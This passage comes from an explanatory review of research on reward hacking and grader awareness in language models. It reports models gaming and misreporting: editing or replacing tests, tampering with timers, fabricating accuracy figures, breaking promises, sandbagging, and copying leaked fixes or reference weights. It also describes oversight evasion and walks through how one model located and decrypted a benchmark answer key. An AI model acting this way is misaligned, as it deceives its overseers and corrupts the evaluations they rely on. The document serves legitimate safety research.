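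When the example tests were visible, many incorrect programs passed them without hard-coding the expected outputs, and far fewer passed by hard-coding them. Even so, hard-coding eventually became the dominant approach.

SimHack needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a detector that can recognise the hacks. It helps developers decide when to stop a run, but stopping the run does not remove the exploit.

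### Finished models and better-protected tests

Researchers can also look for an effect of RL by comparing finished models, without training new ones. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from four developers multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. The models had a command line, and every job had an honest solution. In one job, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It listed the folder's contents, found an index that already held the answers, and copied them in two steps instead of the about eight that an honest search takes.

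The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, but went straight to RL with R1-Zero. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of its attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four types of job. This fits the training experiments, but all of the two models' later training differed, so RL may not account for the whole gap. The comparison also doesn't show whether R1-Zero had earned reward for exploits in training or had just become more persistent in looking for ways to finish a job.

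Thaman also made the environment harder to exploit, partly by removing the grader's files from the model's reach, protecting the code that affected scoring, and checking each step of a job. Exploits fell from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8% on average, while the models completed about the same share of jobs correctly (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

Making the jobs harder increased exploit use in all 13 models. The harder jobs had more data and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same exploits were available. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, although Claude's increase alone is small enough to be chance. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on tasks it struggles with.

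For the models that showed their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the exploit would save time. In one case, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the prediction model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures. R1-Zero was reasoning about a grader, but a person who wanted to skip the work could have reasoned the same way, so the episode isn't evidence that R1-Zero was thinking of itself as a program.

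### Discouraging an exploit that is still open

Developers can't close an exploit they haven't noticed, so researchers have also tried to discourage hacking while leaving the exploit open. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, they used monitors to flag hacks during training. They then either lowered the reward for flagged attempts or excluded those attempts from the weight updates.

With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening, and under both methods the models solved more problems than copies trained with the exploit closed. Screening did slightly worse because it only withholds credit. When the model replaced the test function but also solved the problem, the attempt still counted as correct, so the model could keep replacing the function more often.

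The researchers then simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time. With penalties, one run in three still ended in hacking. In this environment, a correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format. The penalty was also 3, so a hack earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. On average, a hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An ordinary wrong answer earned only 0.5. On problems the model usually got wrong, hacking was still the better choice even though the monitor caught nine out of ten hacks. A larger penalty would have helped, but it would also have punished honest answers more heavily when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

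A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented hacking. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time, yet none of the runs that used it for penalties ended in hacking. Another language model, used as a judge, was right only about half the time during training, but it caught most of the hacks, so penalties still worked. However, it also penalised many honest answers, and the model being trained learned less about programming. With the same judge, screening failed in two runs out of three.

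A model can also exploit the monitor. In one run, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the monitor was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. This looks like evasion, but one run isn't enough to establish that.

Khalifa and colleagues compared penalties with other methods on their number puzzle. Deducting between a quarter and three-quarters of the reward when the model cheated kept cheating below 20%, and the model kept improving at the puzzle. Telling the model not to change the tests also reduced cheating, but the stricter wording reduced its success at the puzzle to zero. Removing the cheating examples before RL worked best, and the model's real success rate reached about 78%. Someone has to check every example against the true answer to do this, but only once.

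Training a model to have a good character doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from learning to hack. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow assigned rules or hold certain values, then applied RL in coding environments with exploits. It measured hacking with tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The models learned to hack despite their earlier training.

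### Correct answers, wrong lesson

All of these countermeasures try to stop training from rewarding a hack, but a model can become more likely to hack even if every answer it learns from is honest. Researchers demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini and simple programming problems that each came with an incorrect test. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones, and it did so in 28% of its answers.

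The researchers kept only honest solutions, which they also inspected by hand. They then trained the model on these solutions without the instruction that had encouraged it to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more often than before training. When they trained it on similar honest solutions but left the instruction in, it hacked less.

The reasoning that came before the answers probably explains this. In about half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, and in about a third it stated an intention to pass them. In one, it noted that it could work around the incorrect tests and then wrote an honest solution anyway. Training on the reasoning along with the answers made such thinking more likely, even when no instruction called for it, and on new problems it sometimes led to a hack. This fits Turner's view that training strengthens the computation that led to an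 answer as well as the answer itself.

The effect depended on how often the model already hacked. The same examples made GPT-4o hack more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers used supervised training, not RL. They don't think this effect is why the leading models hack. But it does mean that a grader that never rewards a hack may still reward thoughts about hacking, if those thoughts often come before correct answers.

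### Permission to cheat

Cheating learned on one task can carry over to others. After RL on the number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Of the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% did so by cheating before any of their training and 38% after it. On the puzzle, the model had overridden the test, but on HumanEval the models hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. IBM Research reports that learning one exploit helped models discover others, and that a model trained on a cheating model's output cheated more.

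MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage code for safety research, and pretend to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training in one kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. One explanation is that the model learns from its own cheating that it is a bad model, and then acts like one elsewhere.

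If hacking leads to wider misbehaviour because the model regards hacking as bad, the wider misbehaviour should disappear when the model regards hacking as acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by telling models during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. These models still learned to hack, but without the wider misbehaviour.

Golechha and colleagues got less consistent results. In one test, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it has a chance to invent a violation. One version of Olmo 3 7B did so in 65% of trials. But its overall misbehaviour score, which combines several tests, was only 12.8%, and copies trained with the exploits closed had also drifted slightly. The most misaligned models trained with hints in the prompt had overall scores between 4% and 6.4%. Inoculation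 prompting had no clear benefit, and models trained with it had the highest rates on two of the tests.

Inoculation prompting did work in Jose and Stastny's experiment. Llama 3.3 70B misbehaved more widely after it learned to hack, but not if the prompt had described hacking as acceptable. They then tried to give the model the same message before RL, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a helpful way for developers to find faults. If this worked, it could protect a model during later training that its developers don't control.

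By most measures, the model had accepted the message. It spoke well of hacking, defended that view in debates, and approved of its own hacks. Yet after RL it misbehaved more than hacking models that had never seen the documents. Its average misbehaviour score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models. The documents had also raised one measure of misbehaviour before RL began, and they made the model learn to hack sooner.

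Documents of this kind can influence what a model learns from hacking. In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it more often gave consequences as its reason when answering ethical questions. They think it is easier to create a new association than to override an old one, and that the model's original training had already linked hacking with bad behaviour. They tested only one model in one environment, and a much larger set of documents might work better. But a model's stated opinion of hacking was a poor predictor of what it would learn from hacking.

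A model's statements about its situation may also be unreliable. Golechha and colleagues found that some models wrote out an honest attempt to solve the problem and then submitted a hack. During tests of misbehaviour, they also told a model that had learned to hack that it was being evaluated. It misbehaved less, and the reduction was larger than when they told it to act ethically. They tried this on only two models, and the differences were small. Still, some of these models may respond to the mere fact that they are being tested. Researchers can examine this directly by changing what a model believes about its grader.

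## Tests of whether models reason about their grader and act on it

To find out whether self-knowledge leads a model to try to raise its score, researchers have to measure both the knowledge and its effect on behaviour. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures self-knowledge with more than 13,000 questions. Some ask a model to recognise its own writing or predict its own behaviour. Others ask whether a text comes from a test or from real use, or give an instruction that the model can follow only if it knows certain facts about itself. All 16 models they tested beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

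In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues looked only at whether models can tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Questions like these measure what a model can work out about its situation when asked, but not whether it thinks about its situation unprompted or acts differently as a result. The answers also become harder to interpret as models reason more. One question in Laine's dataset is whether the question itself is part of how developers oversee the model. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered incorrectly after long, tangled reasoning that left it unclear whether the model lacked the knowledge or had another reason for its answer.

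### Thinking about the grader

That example comes from a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They followed o3 through part of the RL meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training, and looked for metagaming. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grading or hasn't settled whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

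In one task, for example, the instructions told the model not to calculate with code. It decided to obey because "they will see I executed code". In another, the model was given an impossible programming task and considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

The researchers ran checkpoints from this stretch of training on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of attempts in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no tasks of this kind. The model never said this on difficult engineering tasks, so it had not just learned to call everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task. OpenAI has also seen metagaming rise in more recent RL runs.

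Two results suggest that metagaming did not rise just because the model wrote more and so mentioned most things more often. In a task that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. In a quiz where the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training. The researchers saw no such increase when they changed the rule so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. If longer reasoning were the cause, both versions of the quiz should have shown the increase.

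The model also reasoned more explicitly about reward and more often searched its surroundings for a grader that it assumed was there. It increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was scoring or overseeing it. The researchers noticed these words only by reading many transcripts, and a search for "grader" would have missed them.

Over the same period, the observed rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low, so it is unlikely that thoughts about the grader spread mainly because they led to exploits, unless many exploits went unnoticed. Such thoughts can also earn reward without an exploit. If a model guesses that the hidden tests include an empty list, it will write code that can handle one, and RL will reinforce both the guess and the better code. More metagaming also didn't always mean worse behaviour. In a task where the model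 could lie to a safety board about its earlier survey answers, it thought about oversight much more by the end of the run than at the start, but misbehaved about as often.

Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. On the impossible programming job, the rate fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of this RL and the released o3. On the quiz, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share of attempts in which the model deliberately did badly rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the record-keeping task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether metagaming fell on that task because the model stopped thinking about oversight or only because it stopped writing about it.

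In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed awareness that it was in real use.

### When the prompt mentions a grader

One way to measure how much the grader affects a model's behaviour is to give the model a reason to please the grader and see what it does. This is more direct than reading the model's reasoning, which is a poor measure because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it, or mention it and then do something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint from the same o3 run gave an even number.

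In experiments with a toy environment of this kind, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt contains two conflicting requests and the model may think it should follow the one in the metadata. An obvious hint can also look like something the model is meant to use. To make the hint less obvious, researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and still followed it, but it might have thought that decoding the hint was the task.

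Højmark and colleagues also tried a more systematic version, telling models in the prompt that a grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Both the early and the late checkpoint shifted towards the grader's preference. The size of the shift depended on where the preferences appeared in the prompt, and was often larger for the early checkpoint.

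With GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, adding one line could reverse the result. With the preferences in the user's message, the model shifted towards the grader by 40 points when the grader was set against users and by 19 when it was set against leadership. After the researchers added a line naming the task "subtle_bug", which tends to prompt models to reason about what a task is testing, the model shifted away from the grader by 5 and 9 points respectively. One transcript included reasoning about whether the stated preference was a trap. When a model treats a task as a possible test, its answer may reflect only its guess about what the testers want.

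### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To avoid this, the researchers changed what the model believed without mentioning it in the prompt. They trained two copies of the same model on invented blog posts, memos, manuals and other documents. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy read about 4,600 documents on the grader and about as many on users. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

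Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with nothing in the prompt about what the grader or users preferred. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between them:

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, and R is the share of answers that have it. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points in the direction the grader prefers. It would be negative if the model followed users instead, and about zero if the documents made no difference.

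The experiment needs both beliefs because an earlier version had a problem. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to help its users might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards. It can't easily assume this if it has also learned that users want the opposite.

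Percentage points can hide a large effect when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%. For most of their comparisons, the researchers therefore used log-odds:

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

With rates of 70% and 30%, Δ is 1.69. With rates of 98% and 90%, the gap is only 8 points, but Δ is still 1.69, because the odds change by the same factor of 5.4.

They used three features that are a matter of taste: comprehensions, single or double quotation marks, and whether the code catches errors or stops when one occurs. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while programming.

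This experiment comes closer to the ferry story than the one in which models read invented documents about exploits. Its documents describe OpenAI's graders in general, so a model has to work out that such a grader might be scoring its current task. One late o3 checkpoint explicitly reasoned that the conversation might be part of RL training, recalled that the graders reward single quotes, and used them throughout. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, and other copies may have changed their style without any such reasoning. Choosing quotation marks to get a higher score is also very different from extracting an answer from the training setup.

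### Checking the measure

The researchers first checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the party each version was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

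They blame the training of that version, which had learned its aim less thoroughly than the others. The original gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader before they trained it to please anyone. This explanation is reasonable, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence about a model's aims. A change in the gap after further training is better evidence, since any bias in the documents would affect both measurements.

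Redwood Research supplied two models for such a comparison, which it had trained by RL on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the hacking one. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers had already noticed a weaker tendency to hack in Kimi, which is consistent with its smaller increase.

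The documents contained nothing about editing tests. Learning that exploit had apparently made the models more responsive to a grader's preferences in general, even about style. This somewhat supports the idea that the habit carries over to new settings, though the evidence comes from only two models.

### The gap over o3's training

The researchers then measured four checkpoints from the o3 run. They trained 36 copies of each to cover every combination of preferences and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the average gap grew in the grader's favour against all three opponents, and the estimated probability that each increase was real was almost exactly 1. Gaps that didn't involve the grader, such as the one between users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

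The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results on other tasks were mixed. On a set that combined programming with ethical dilemmas, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown, so it probably shrank, and they don't know why.

They also tested whether the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. In this task, the model must promise its supervisor never to use an editing tool in order to get permission to use it. It can finish the job only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

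| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewarded finishing as it had before reading any documents. It became honest after reading that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the job finished. If its honesty depends on what the grader rewards, the model may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading.

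In a task where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. The documents described similar dilemmas, in which a rule blocks a task and an agent must either secretly break the rule or admit failure. The results therefore show that the late checkpoint applied what it had read to a closely related case. They don't show how it would behave in long, complicated jobs, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

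### Did the model care more, or just remember more?

A gap could grow during training because the later checkpoint recalled the documents better. It did mention their contents more often. In the ten sets of tasks involving alignment dilemmas, about 1% of the answers with the longest reasoning mentioned a preference from the documents at the early checkpoint, compared with 11% at the late one.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap with the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each opponent. This is reassuring, but it rests on few examples, because on those ten sets the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and on several it kept none. The increase also remained when they compared answers whose reasoning was similar in length.

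The grader may simply come to mind more easily, and this explanation is harder to rule out. On the four sets of tasks where the researchers checked, the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned what users, the leadership or EU law preferred, though they could usually recall it when asked. So a model that followed the grader may often have done so without thinking about its users, rather than choosing to overrule them.

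Højmark and colleagues found a similar imbalance in gpt-oss-120b and think it reflects the model's goals. The version trained to please the leadership recalled EU law's preference only 27% of the time when asked directly. When they trained it on the same documents about EU law without the opposing ones, it recalled the preference every time, so it could learn the fact, but the opposing documents interfered with recall. In some answers it recalled both preferences, then gave the leadership's to please the leadership.

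That explanation is convincing for a model that the researchers had trained to please someone. For o3, another possible explanation is that a grader is more closely associated with programming than a user or a law is. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with programming, but haven't yet done so. They do point out that the gap also grew on tasks built around dilemmas about sabotage or oversight, where programming is less central.

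All of this study's evidence that the gap grows during RL comes from one run of one family of models. The effect did not reproduce on Olmo 3, which counts against assuming that RL always produces it. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before getting reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model may only mean that the recipe doesn't suit it.

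### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

Researchers can also look for thoughts about the grader in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report Anthropic published with the model. A monitor that reads internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

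Anthropic used probes on Claude Fable 5 and found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. This difference grew over training, and so did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. The researchers then used steering to suppress the model's representation of the grader while it worked, which changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the awareness itself.

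The effect was mostly on style. With less grader awareness, the model used fewer of the presentation habits that its graders encouraged, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in bad behaviour. The representations were also less active in deployment than in the training environments where the researchers had found them. Fable 5's awareness of its grader did help it earn reward, but the measured effect was closer to learning its graders' stylistic preferences than to extracting the right answers.

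### What the critics dispute

Critics object that metagaming has no clear definition. A language model receives only text, and any capable reader considers where a text came from and what its writer wanted. Whether a thought lies "outside the story" therefore depends on what the researcher had in mind, which the model has no access to. Even reasoning about whether it should consider the grader counts as metagaming, so a model can't avoid metagaming by being careful.

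Defenders of the term "metagaming" reply that the distinction seems clear enough in some cases. For example, a model given an ordinary task might reason that it shouldn't cheat because a monitor might be watching, even though the task doesn't mention one. They accept that the definition is loose and would welcome a better one. They also say they never meant metagaming to count as misbehaviour. OpenAI describes it as harmless in itself, and found no sign of the villainous persona that other researchers have seen in models trained on bad behaviour.

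Another objection is that RL has taught these models reflexes, which earned reward in training and now appear where they earn nothing, much as Turner's account would predict. In everyday use, coding models have faults, such as making unfinished work sound finished, that often persist after the user has made it clear they are unwelcome. A model flexibly trying to please whoever judges it would correct them. The critics add that models behave well in a lot of ordinary work, which would be strange if they were always pursuing a score.

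The experiment with two copies is the main reply, since a fixed reflex wouldn't change when the model's beliefs about the grader changed. The critics accept this result. They think models do adapt to their graders in tasks that look graded, but that behaviour elsewhere may be of a different kind. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They chose programming because developers train models heavily on it and its tasks often contain clear signs of grading. The two sides still disagree about how much of a model's real work looks graded to it. Defenders of the reward-seeking view say that reward hacking occurs fairly regularly in ordinary coding, while some critics say they hardly ever see it.

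Readers of the study also asked whether the method works only because no developer has yet trained models to be suspicious of invented documents. The researchers think this may well be part of the reason. They expect false documents to become less effective as models form a more coherent picture of the world, and they think developers could probably train even current models to recognise implanted facts. They searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs that their models already had doubts and found one example, in which a model trained to hack wrote that what it had learned about the graders might be "a red herring". The search could only find doubts that a model had written down.

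## Frontier models that looked up or extracted answers in training and evaluation

In the experiments described so far, researchers left the exploits open on purpose or planted the beliefs they wanted to study. Models have also found answers that their developers left accessible by mistake. Most of the known cases come from tests, in which the model's weights don't change, but at least one comes from training.

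### Copied code during training

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen models with 27 billion weights on four kinds of work at once: repairing software, adding features to it, operating a computer from the command line, and office tasks. In a feature task, the model reads a description of what a program should do and writes the missing code, often across several files. It earns a reward of 1 if the program then passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise. Before training, the researchers had a model attempt 3,096 feature tasks eight times each, and it failed every attempt on 83% of them.

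The missing code still existed elsewhere on the machine. Building a software project can leave copies of its files in other folders, and the machine may also hold an installed version or a compressed package. In one early run, the model took code from existing copies in 12.3% of its attempts at feature tasks. These made up 42.8% of the attempts that earned reward. An attempt that used a copy was therefore about five times as likely to earn reward as one that didn't:

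(42.8 / 12.3) ÷ (57.2 / 87.7) ≈ 5.3

In this run, training rewarded an exploit the developers hadn't planned, and on tasks the model couldn't do honestly, copying was the only success RL could reinforce. The researchers give a single figure for the whole run, so it's unclear whether copying became more common as training continued. They don't report the model reasoning about being tested, and it didn't need to, since a programmer who found an old copy of the missing code might use it too.

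The models also took answers from Git, which most software projects use to record changes to their code. On one repair task, a model displayed the change that had fixed the bug, edited the faulty function to match, and checked the result.

After identifying the leaks, Zhang and colleagues deleted the history that contained fixes, the leftover build files, the installed copies and the duplicate source folders. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before scoring, so that a model couldn't gain by editing them. If a model has already learned to look for answers, these measures don't remove that habit.

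### Fixes from a project's future

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding models, is built from bugs that developers have already fixed in public projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the project as it was before the fix, and the benchmark runs the project's own tests on the model's repair. In 2025, researchers noticed that the copies of some projects still contained a record of later changes. Some models had listed these changes and read the one that fixed the bug.

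Members of the SWE-bench team said this was an ordinary bug. They had written code to hide the later history and had believed it was enough. They have since fixed the bug.

A similar leak affected SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which some models went to the change containing the fix after exploring almost none of the code. The models could also access hidden test files and answer files on the machine.

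A project's history can remain on the web after it is deleted from the machine. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, which develops AI coding models, describes an agent that tried to get around such a deletion. After the company cleaned the local copy of a project, the agent tried to download the project again from the code-hosting site GitHub and search its history for a term from the task. The command failed. Poolside considered blocking GitHub altogether but found this harder than expected.

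Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, went further in 2026. It deletes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks network access, except to approved sources of software packages. Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench under these conditions and found a growing gap between the new scores and the ordinary ones. Looked-up fixes probably explain much of the gap, but the stricter setup also prevents some legitimate work, since programmers often consult a project's history and look things up online. For this reason, Cursor prefers tests built from private projects.

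The commands in these cases don't show whether a model thought it was in a test, because someone repairing an old version of a program would also sensibly check whether its developers had already fixed the bug.

### Timers and reference answers

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, has found models changing their scores as well as copying answers. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 summarises METR's tests of early versions of the model. METR detected attempted reward hacking in about 1% of all task runs, but the rate varied a lot between tasks. In one task, the model had to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a very short time whether or not the calculation had become faster.

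METR published a longer report in June 2025 on reward hacking by o3 and other recent models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises the conclusion that the models were aware users didn't want them to cheat and cheated anyway. This is evidence against the idea that they had misunderstood their instructions. But they need not have reasoned about being programs in a test, because a model can know what a user wants without thinking about its own situation.

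In another of METR's tasks, the model being tested has to speed up a script that trains a small language model, and the resulting weights must closely match those of a reference model. The reference weights are on the same machine, so the model being tested can copy them and skip the training. METR reported that models did this, or something similar, in almost every run.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, written by a software engineer after a one-week project, reports the same behaviour from o3 in all ten runs. Adding a sentence telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model didn't help, and neither did a longer prompt that listed copying among the things it must not do. The engineer then added a warning that "any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", and o3 cheated in three runs out of ten. The cheating returned when the engineer rewrote the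 task as a casual request from a colleague on the way to lunch.

A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance, although the engineer used another language model to judge which runs were hacks and checked its judgments on only a few examples. The rule against copying had no effect, but the threat to the score did. This is what we would expect from the kind of model Cotra describes, one that aims to score highly. The warning might also have worked by making it clearer that the rule was serious.

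In some of its visible messages, o3 mentioned an "autograder environment", and in one it wrote that real training was unnecessary for scoring. The engineer took such remarks as signs that the model was aware of being tested. They are weak evidence of that, because the instructions described a score and the program that calculated it, so the model could have mentioned the grader just because it had read about it there.

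### An answer key on the public web

The closest match to the ferry story happened when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI that measures how well AI agents find obscure facts on the web. In one version of the test, a coordinating agent divided each question among other agents, which could search the web, open pages and run code.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that on two questions, the model worked out that it was being tested, identified the test and decrypted the answer key. It began with an ordinary search. In one case it processed about 30 million tokens, covering dozens of websites and twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to examine the question itself, which was so oddly specific that the model suspected someone had invented it, perhaps for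 an exam or an AI benchmark.

It first guessed, wrongly, that "maybe this is a question from the GAIA benchmark dataset", another test for AI agents. It also considered whether the question was unanswerable and meant to test whether an AI would admit this. It ruled out GAIA after comparing its question with 122 published GAIA questions, then continued through a list of other benchmarks. Eventually it sent agents to look for BrowseComp and for the method OpenAI had used to scramble the answers.

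The method, called XOR, compares the bits of a text with the bits of a key and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Doing this again with the same key restores the text, so anyone who has the key can read the answers. For example, a computer stores the letter "n" as 01101110. Combining this with the key 10110010 gives 11011100, and combining that with the key again gives 01101110.

The model found the method and the password in public code and wrote a program to apply them. Its web tool couldn't read the original file's format, so the model found another copy on the AI website Hugging Face and unscrambled all 1,266 answers. It checked the answer to one question with an ordinary web search before submitting it, but submitted the answer to the other directly from the key.

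On another 16 questions, the model tried the same approach but failed, for example because a site required a login. In four cases, the model switched entirely from looking for the answer to looking for the test, and never gave a usable answer. Anthropic takes the 18 attempts as a sign that the pattern is reproducible.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records how much such shortcuts affected the scores. An improved check flagged 11 answers (0.87% of the questions) in the multi-agent version and 3 (0.24%) in the best single-agent run. These percentages count every answer the model reached in an unintended way, although they are sometimes taken as the rate at which it recognised the test. Only 2 of the 11 multi-agent answers involved working out which test the question came from.

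For the multi-agent run, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 flagged questions. The model still got 8 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent run, Anthropic marked the 3 flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent run may have had more flagged answers because it searched more, but the counts are small enough that chance could also explain much of the difference.

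### How strong was the lock?

Anthropic says this is the first documented case of a model working backwards from a question to an unnamed test and its answers. It doesn't consider the episode an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search, but it thinks the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to finish a long and difficult task.

flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a polemical blog post, objects that the model didn't break any encryption. Each row of OpenAI's public file contains a scrambled question, a scrambled answer and the password. The password is a marker string whose usual purpose is to help developers notice if a test has got into their training data. OpenAI had also published the few lines of code that unscramble the answers. Scrambling of this kind keeps the answers out of ordinary search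 results, but it doesn't stop anyone who looks for the code.

The post also points out that real access controls worked. Login requirements blocked six attempts, and file-type restrictions stopped three more. The model got past the file-type restrictions only when it found a copy in a readable format elsewhere.

The objection is right that the encryption was weak, so the model did not defeat a serious security measure. But the model still inferred from an odd question that it was in a test and then identified the test, which is the more unusual part of the case. Weak protection is also realistic for training environments, and the copies of missing code that Zhang and colleagues' model used had none.

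A person given an impossible quiz question might also look for the answer sheet, but Claude's reasoning was more specific to its own situation. It guessed that it was taking a benchmark written to test AI agents, and combined that guess with general knowledge about benchmarks, much as the model in the ferry story does. However, Claude made the guess only after ordinary searching had failed, and the answers were on the public web rather than in the memory of the machine scoring it. Because this was a test rather than training, no training signal reinforced the search for the answer key.

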